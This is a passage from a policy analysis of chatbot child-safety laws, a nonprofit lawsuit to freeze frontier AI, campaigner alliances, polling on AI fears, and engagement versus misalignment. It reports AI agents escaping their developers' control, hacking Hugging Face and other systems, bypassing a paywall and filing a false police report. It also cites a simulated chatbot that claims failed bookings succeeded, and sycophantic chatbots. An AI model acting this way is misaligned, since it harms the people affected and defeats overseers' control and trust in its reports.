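Connecticut took an approach much like the one Newsom had vetoed. Its law bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This gives companies a strong reason to test carefully. But language models are so flexible that a determined user can often get something harmful out of them, so a strict court could treat the law as a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

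New York's twelve prohibitions have a different weakness. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that they leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that remembers a child's exam and asks how it went could be forming an improper bond or just being useful.

### Do the borrowed rules work?

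Ambrose argues that legislators are recycling rules that already fail for social media and suit chatbots even less. She objects to age verification, bans for minors, legal time limits and what she calls the "addiction" narrative. To confirm that a user is 15, a company has to check everyone, so adults must also prove their age and companies collect more personal data. She would prefer parents to mark a device as a child's once. Apps and websites would then receive a signal and block adult material.

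She accepts that suicides and other tragedies have created a need for rules. She wants legislators to address conversations about suicide, set standards for AI that offers professional services, and encourage better parental controls. Most of the state laws already do some of this, so describing them as social media rules applied to chatbots is misleading. That description fits the GUARD Act better, because the bill would require age checks for every chatbot, including those used only for spreadsheets.

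It would be fairer to call the borrowed rules unproven than ineffective, because many of the social media laws are new and courts have blocked others on free-speech grounds before anyone could measure their effects.

The bills' supporters reply that parents cannot manage this alone. "Can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms," Newsom said when he signed California's laws. Jane Doe told senators that her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set. Prinstein said it was weak to tell parents to apply the brakes when companies had jammed the accelerator. New York's legislators have also tried to limit the loss of privacy by requiring companies to offer a way to prove age without government identification and to delete the data afterwards.

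Jane Doe's experience counts against relying on parents, as Ambrose would, but it also counts against time limits, because the controls that failed included one. A limit that the company enforces should be harder to evade than one on a child's phone, although a teenager can still open a second account or use another app.

The trials of sycophantic chatbots support Ambrose on time limits, since flattery did harm without any extra use, and shorter sessions would not necessarily have helped. But the same result counts against her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy". Although the trials involved adults and are only a rough guide to children, they suggest that legislators should worry more about what a chatbot does in the first ten minutes than about whether it suggests a break after three hours.

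### Laws about catastrophe

California and New York have also passed laws about the most capable AI models. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, two weeks before SB 243, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

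SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would fall outside that definition because they would be separate incidents. A law on companion chatbots would cover such a product, but it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53, as signed in 2025, might not have required a report on that attack either, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

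In 2023, Altman proposed licences and independent audits for powerful AI models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a licence to build such a model. SB 53 does not require an independent audit either, although California now requires one for chatbots that children use. Legislators may find it easier to write rules for a familiar harm than for a disaster that has not happened. They also face fewer objections from Washington when they act to protect children.

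In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision had no specific exemption for child safety. Senators negotiated one, but it would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had spent years working on children's online safety, withdrew her support for the compromise, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. At the September hearing, Klobuchar asked whether any of the witnesses thought states should be stopped from regulating AI, and none did.

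In December 2025, President Trump tried another route with an executive order that told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, except those that protect children. The law would spare much of SB 1119 but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It might not spare New York's original companion law, which protects users of every age. The order also set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and the child safety exemption does not limit which laws they can challenge.

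## Have child-safety campaigners and AI-risk campaigners joined forces?

The exemption for child safety in Trump's order gives people with other worries about AI a reason to ally with parents, though some were already doing so. On 12 November 2026 Heat Initiative, a group that presses technology companies to protect children, joined three other nonprofits in asking a California court to stop five companies from building more advanced AI. Child-safety campaigners and campaigners who worry about losing control of AI now share spokespeople, lawyers and some money, and they sign the same declarations. But they still mostly ask for different things, and some of the best-known children's organisations did not sign the largest joint declaration.

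### A lawsuit to freeze AI

Heat Initiative's partners in the suit are Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; the Alliance for Secure AI, a watchdog launched in 2025; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the sister organisation of a new campaign called Irreplaceable. The four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their lawyers have similarly mixed backgrounds. Matthew Platkin sued Meta, TikTok and Discord over harm to children when he was attorney general of New Jersey. Tyler Whitmer works for the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

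The four nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private group ask a judge to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. In this case they say the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

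- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing AGI, or superintelligence, which would outperform people at most intellectual work
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

None of these practices specifically concerns children, and the complaint's opening pages do not mention children. Public Citizen announced the suit with a headline about bioweapons and cyberattacks (*Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

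Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners begin their evidence of harm with the attack on Hugging Face in July. They add that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. Some of these incidents are much more serious than others, and none is close to the catastrophe the nonprofits want to prevent. The nonprofits connect the incidents to that catastrophe by quoting warnings from the defendant companies' own leaders, which they say are correct. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and his company has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

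*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes two orders that the nonprofits want. The first would forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit. The second would forbid letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable AI on their own.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of danger persuasive but thinks the nonprofits will struggle to win a freeze. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a model with being unable to control it, and he points out that people use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. The comparison is generous to the AI companies because regulators approve aircraft and medicines only after extensive tests. But he is right that a freeze goes far beyond the harm so far. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its agents out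 of other people's computers without stopping it from building better models. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies. They say dangerous AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work, which for Heat Initiative presumably includes work for children. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023.

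Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately reply. No company had filed a response in court by the next day. OpenAI may argue that it has already slowed down. After Florida asked a judge in September to restrict OpenAI's new models, the company said it had paused training the most capable ones until it had more safeguards. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses four of the same companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

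### What people thought they were signing

The joint campaigning began well before the lawsuit. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, another group that works on extreme risks, reported more than 50,000 signatories.

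Leading AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, but the institute had also recruited people with no connection to the field, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) introduced the couple as "digital safety advocates". They also drew publicity, as in O'Brien's (2025) report headlined *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

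The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the Statement for reasons that had little to do with losing control of AI. Gizmodo noted that he had written an opinion piece against Meta's chatbots. In his comment on the Statement, he asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make a fortune from ads, and said this was what the companies mean by superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for AI that can outperform every human at most cognitive tasks. Building such AI doesn't require selling ads, and a company could sell ads to children for years without coming close to building it. So although Gordon-Levitt's signature shows that he and the institute distrust the same companies, it doesn't show that they fear the same thing.

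Prince Harry is a clearer link between the two causes because he has campaigned on both. He and Meghan had started a network for parents worried about social media, and in 2024 he warned the Clinton Global Initiative, an annual charity conference, about its effect on young people. He returned on 23 September 2026 and said companion chatbots were even more dangerous. AI "doesn't just want your attention, it wants your attachment", he said, according to the Associated Press's *Prince Harry warns AI chatbots can be more dangerous than social media* (2026). A month after Meta's $18 billion settlement, he also called bans, settlements and payouts "incomplete remedies".

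Harry was not the first to contrast attention with attachment. In December 2025 an open letter in Psychiatric Times (2025), with about 1,200 signatures, argued that social media had "hacked attention" and that AI was "hacking attachment". The Center for Humane Technology named the "attachment economy" the next month. Harry's version is catchier, but the chatbot's maker wants the attachment, not the chatbot itself.

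### Thirty-three principles

Agreement is easier to see in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026. Its supporters worked on it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to approve it. The declaration repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds that nobody should design AI to improve itself autonomously. It also opposes AI that causes addiction through "manipulation, sycophantic validation, or attachment formation". One principle would make executives criminally liable both for prohibited products aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

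Three of the four plaintiffs in the November lawsuit endorsed it, as did Whitmer's legal group, the Center for Humane Technology, Tech Justice Law, Parents RISE! and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign to stop the development of superintelligence, also endorsed it. Megan Garcia and Tristan Harris signed it. It is fair to speak of an alliance, at least among these groups.

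However, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and Jonathan Haidt's organisation, The Anxious Generation, are not listed. They may not have been asked, or they may have had other reasons. Signing a list of 33 principles also requires little commitment. A parents' group can support the ones about children and give little thought to self-improving AI, and an AI-risk group can do the reverse. Heat Initiative went much further when it put its name to a lawsuit.

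### Parents and experts

AI-risk groups have also joined campaigns about children. In May 2025 Encode, a youth-led group concerned with catastrophic risk that later helped to sponsor California's SB 53, joined Fairplay, Haidt's group and Public Citizen in signing a letter demanding that Meta stop offering chatbots to minors. Encode's Adam Billen made the engagement argument in almost the same words as critics of social media, accusing Meta of exposing children to companions "designed to maximize engagement through sexual and romantic content", as quoted in Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025).

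The Future of Life Institute has spent far more on the subject. In February 2026 it began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million called Protect What's Human, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put its spending in North Carolina at $1.2 million. The National (2026) reported that in one of the ads, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and "first dates that shaped us", and says machines cannot raise children. Garcia helped launch the campaign, and in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) she says people should care for children, "not machines designed to get more clicks for money".

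A month later Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion apps. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, but the institute's partnership was with the governor's agencies and isn't evidence that the institute was involved in the suit.

These groups have good reason to work with parents like Garcia. She can describe what happened to her son, whereas a future catastrophe has no victims who can testify yet. Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, began in March 2026 with a video of parents' testimony to Congress. Child safety is also popular. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports polling in which 77% of people agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. Only human control of AI had more support, at 83%.

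Child-safety lawyers also bring methods that have worked. Consumer-protection suits had already cost Meta billions by the time Platkin and his colleagues turned to the danger of losing control of AI. In return, children's groups get advertising they could hardly afford and help from people who understand how AI models fail. When a company promises that a new safeguard will protect teenagers, a safety researcher can explain why a model may pass a short test and still encourage a suicidal boy after hundreds of messages.

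### Ban, freeze or redesign

Children's groups mostly want companies to redesign chatbots or keep them away from young people. In November 2025, a coalition that included Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and Haidt's group proposed limiting chatbots that behave like humans to adults, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). Fairplay's *Childhood Made by Humans* also calls for a five-year pause on AI in schools, a demand unrelated to how capable the models are.

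People worried about advanced AI disagree about what to ask for. The Statement's signatories want a ban on superintelligence, while the four nonprofits want AI frozen at its November 2026 level. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked in July 2026 only for help building the tools to slow down if that becomes necessary.

These demands are compatible, but winning one would do little for the others. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, was less capable than OpenAI's best model in November 2026, so the freeze would allow it and every companion chatbot then on sale. Meta could keep making its characters more engaging, since its engineers had done so while the model got worse at mathematics. An adults-only rule would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

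A company can therefore satisfy one side and ignore the other. OpenAI, which backed California's law named after Adam Raine, can offer parents a safer chatbot and still have a product to sell, but it has no similar compromise to offer people who want it to stop building more capable models. Those people have reason to fear that legislators will deal with children's chatbots and go no further, which is roughly what would happen under Trump's proposed federal law.

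Other critics have the opposite worry, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that companies are already doing. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected on these grounds. They also thought such warnings made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were, a complaint similar to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's about "criti-hype". Elon Musk gave them some grounds for suspicion. He signed the call for a pause and then started his own AI company, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports.

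The November lawsuit puts the companies in an awkward position. The nonprofits can use warnings from the companies' leaders as evidence of danger, and the companies could call those warnings advertising only by admitting that they exaggerated. But Amodei could reply that the danger is real and that careful companies should be the ones to face it. A judge cannot test his 25% estimate, because it is a guess about the future. The hacking incidents are better evidence, and they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a marketing story.

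### Who pays for the alliance

Some in the AI industry suspect that donors are behind much of this cooperation. In 2025, during a legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode, and asked about their funding. Encode said it had no money from Musk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, that group objected to the subpoenas and has also criticized Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. Musk seems unlikely to have sponsored the November lawsuit, since SpaceX, which he runs, is among the companies the nonprofits are suing.

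The Future of Life Institute better supports the industry's case. It became rich in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. It has since funded both the Center for Humane Technology and the advertisements that Garcia helped to launch, so it has clearly done a lot to bring the two causes together.

The evidence about other donors is thinner. Three senior people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, signed the declaration. Omidyar also belongs to Humanity AI, a group of funders that has committed $500 million to what the MacArthur Foundation calls a people-centred future for AI. But the signatures are not evidence of a grant, and neither Swenson nor Claims Journal names a funder of the November suit.

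Money doesn't explain why these campaigners care. Garcia was suing Character.AI more than a year before the institute's advertisements appeared, and Public Citizen had been fighting large companies for half a century. The industry is also spending heavily. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, at least 12 times the budget for Protect What's Human.

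The Irreplaceable campaign seems to consider the alliance unfinished. On its website, it accuses AI companies of making children less safe and of building a "doomsday machine". Its *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for bringing child-safety groups together with labour, consumer and climate organisations, and the campaign hopes to have binding federal rules by January 2030.

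## What does the public worry about, and has the argument changed minds?

The Irreplaceable campaign can get binding federal rules by 2030 only if enough voters press for them. Most Americans already want the government to restrain AI, but their reasons only partly match the campaigners'.

### Hackers, jobs and human contact

In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several dangers of AI on one scale. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, and 65% that it will eliminate many jobs. The figure was 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for growing inequality and 33% for human extinction. None of these dangers specifically concerns children or companionship. The fear about decisions comes closest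 to the engagement argument, though it also covers relying on a chatbot for everyday choices such as what to eat.

Three weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival, more than twice ABC's figure for extinction. The wording probably explains most of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can truthfully say that they are concerned and also that the risk isn't high. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

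People agree more about policy. The research centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But "human control" can mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over or having a doctor check a diagnosis, so people with quite different worries can support it.

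The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, sponsored a poll in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people may see a conditional pause as a way of slowing down, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

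Many Americans also expect AI to harm relationships. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Half said more use of AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better. Pew also asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, while 18% mentioned false information and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI.

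These answers are useful because respondents gave them unprompted. But Pew's largest category combines lost friendships with lazy thinking, and Pew quotes a teacher in it who worries about children's curiosity. Its category for control includes an answer from a man who expects society to regulate AI too slowly, which is a different concern from a machine pursuing its own goals. The 27% and 17% also amount to only about 15% and 10% of all adults.

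### Companions, parents and teenagers

Common Sense Media's best-known survey on companion chatbots, published in July 2025, covered 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, but 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters designed for personal conversation, and some teenagers may have taken that to include ChatGPT.

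The figures for adults are much lower, but they measure something different. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026 and found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Pew asked adults what they use chatbots for, while Common Sense Media counted teenagers who had ever tried a particular kind of product. The gap between 72% and 4% is therefore weak evidence of how much lonelier, or more attached, teenagers are.

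In Pew's 2026 survey, only 7% of adults said chatbots hurt their own relationships, while 6% said they helped and 35% said they did neither. The rest mostly didn't use chatbots. Half the country expected AI to damage people's relationships in general, so much of this worry must be about other people. Communication researchers have long found, similarly, that people tend to think television and advertising influence others more than themselves. The worry could still be justified, since parents may be thinking of their children, and people who depend on a chatbot may not notice how it affects them.

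In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of the parents surveyed worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship. Among all respondents, slightly more were concerned about relationships (60%) than about jobs (57%). But they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

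The Project Liberty Institute, another sponsor with a cause, wants people to have more control over their online data. It surveyed Americans with the polling firm SSRS in October 2025, and 56% thought AI would harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships (Edison Research, 2025). Among those under 30, 61% thought so. The overall figure is six points above Pew's from June, but two surveys by different organisations don't establish a trend.

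Pollsters have mostly asked about AI on its own, so there is little direct evidence on whether people think the government waited too long to act on social media, or which technology they think is worse for children. The closest evidence comes from Seismic's research, where many respondents brought up social media companies and their leaders as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public is ready to hear a similar case about AI. They may be right, but people who distrust both Meta and OpenAI might simply distrust large companies.

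### Most of the rise came in 2023

Pew has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021, so its surveys are the best guide to whether people have become more worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest round, which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. The table shows the percentage who feel more concerned than excited.

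| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. Megan Garcia's lawsuit, the Raines' lawsuit, the parents' Senate testimony and the first chatbot laws all came after that rise. If they made the country as a whole more worried about AI, answers to this question did not show it.

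The total is flat because two large changes cancel out. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. People with teenage children are mostly between about 35 and 60, so most belong either to the 30 to 49 group, whose concern has hardly changed, or to the 50 to 64 group, whose concern has fallen. One would expect concern to have risen in these groups if warnings about children were driving opinion, though Pew did not report parents separately.

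Answers to other repeated questions have become more negative more recently. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Some of that change came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share who expected more harm than good in their daily lives also rose over that period, by 11 points to 55%.

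Gallup (2026) similarly found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years. Those two years included the months after Garcia sued Character.AI, so her case did not immediately turn general opinion against AI.

Some survey results can't be compared directly over time. Pew reports that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but it changed the question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while in 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use them. Use has almost certainly grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

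In February 2026, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The two figures give no sign of a large jump over the summer, but they can't rule out a small one because they aren't directly comparable. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's results chose one of three speeds.

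### The parties change places

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. A partisan gap has since opened on other questions. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the October poll that ABC reported, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

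The clearest evidence of a shift comes from a question researchers asked twice. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence hardly changed.

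Campaigners probably did not cause this reversal, because parents and attorneys general from both parties had made the case against chatbots. A change of president is a simpler explanation. Donald Trump took office between the two surveys and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Gottfried and colleagues found a matching change in attitudes to the government. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in it to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

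Democrats and Republicans still largely agree on what to do about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties gave priority to keeping AI under human control, and 39% of all adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### What headlines and slogans can do

Experiments can show how an argument affects the people who hear it, which polls can't. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others had argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits, and then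 asked what worried them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Hoes for dismissing existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study, but accepts the finding because any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

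This is good evidence that one fear does not displace another in readers' minds, at least for the few minutes after they see a headline. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, where a story or hearing on one subject can take the place of one on another. Hoes listed bias, misinformation and job loss as present harms. A story about a lonely teenager might have a different effect, and could even make people more afraid of losing control of AI if it persuades them that the companies are reckless.

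To find out which messages would get people to act, the Seismic Foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans with the agency Blue State on 20 and 21 October 2025. The foundation wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw a different set of four messages and chose the most and least compelling. A message scored above zero if people chose it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

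Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of the six themes, its best result in any age group. One low-scoring message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have averaged about zero.

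Forced choices like these rank messages clearly, but they can't show that even the top-ranked message would get anyone to sign a petition. Focus groups also gave campaigners a reason to focus on children rather than jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected the problem to politics. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

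Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to know this because they worry about catastrophe, and they think public anger over jobs and children can create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Their advice gives AI-risk groups a practical reason to campaign on child safety, whether or not they accept the engagement argument. The advice predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents that escaped their developers' control began to appear in the news.

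They also point to Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the subject. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when reports of Adam Raine's death spread and searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply. The timing suggests that his parents' case made some people curious about regulation, though many of those searching may have been journalists, students or people who already agreed with the Raines.

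### Why a rise after a campaign proves little

Pew's 14-point jump came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, while Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were giving "The AI Dilemma". In the same months, tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known scientists warned of extinction. A national poll can't show which of these events caused the rise, or whether only one did. Worry can also lead to campaigns, because campaigners choose subjects that people already care about, as Seismic's test was meant to help them do.

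Measuring a campaign's effect requires a comparison with people it did not reach. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements made this possible because they targeted only five states. If worry rose by 8 points in those states and by 6 points elsewhere (invented figures), the advertisements would account for about 2 points, provided opinion in the five states would otherwise have moved as it did in the rest of the country. National polls include too few people from those states to detect such a small effect. The five states hold about 9% of the population, so around 190 of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents would live there, and the margin of error for so few people is at least 7 points either way.

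Direct experience of chatbots could also have changed people's minds, although frequent users are less worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 42% of people who interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it less than several times a week. YouGov found in March 2026 that 62% of people who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it. Still, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried about AI.

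Fear for jobs is a more likely explanation. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while their general concern rose from 39% to 55%. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 also found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. But a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Job fears also can't explain everything. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points.

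The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after Quinnipiac's March survey and Pew's June survey, so it cannot explain the souring of opinion that those surveys recorded. It may well explain why hacking topped voters' list of dangers in October. By then, those voters had also heard AI executives call for a slowdown and candidates argue about data centres, which about two-thirds of Americans did not want built.

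## What does the engagement argument reveal and hide, compared with misalignment?

Voters can support stricter rules for AI without deciding whether the problem lies with the companies or their models. Legislators and engineers have to decide, because a rule that changes what a company wants may do nothing about a model that doesn't behave as the company intends.

The engagement argument is mainly about the gap between what users need and what a company wants, while the misalignment argument is about the gap between what the company wants and what its model does. Korinek and Balwit (2022) made a similar distinction in *Aligned with Whom?*, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects.

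### Loyalty and control

A product can have either gap, both or neither.

| | The model does what the company wants | The model does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants what users need | A tutoring company wants pupils to learn fractions, and its chatbot teaches them | A travel company wants honest bookings, but its chatbot learns to say that failed bookings went through |
| The company wants something that harms users | A companion company wants people to stay longer, and its chatbot makes them feel guilty for leaving | Facebook ranked posts by engagement to make money, and its formula also promoted outrage that its engineers had not wanted |

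The tutor and the companion company are invented examples, but the false bookings come from simulations by Williams and colleagues. The companion chatbot does what its company wants but harms its users, so an engineer who checked only whether it met the company's goals would find nothing wrong.

In practice it can be hard to tell a failure of social alignment from a failure of direct alignment, because both can involve the same software and the same harm. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer called Mark, who builds a recommender system to maximise engagement and finds that it makes people more polarised. If Mark carries on, they call this a failure of social alignment. If he is dismayed, they call it a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

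Nobody can identify the gap by examining the model alone, because it also depends on what the company wanted. That is one reason lawyers fight over internal messages. Once Mark knows about the polarisation, he is choosing to let it continue, and the control gap becomes a loyalty gap. By that standard, OpenAI did fairly well with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. Facebook did worse with reshares because it was slower to act after recognising the problem.

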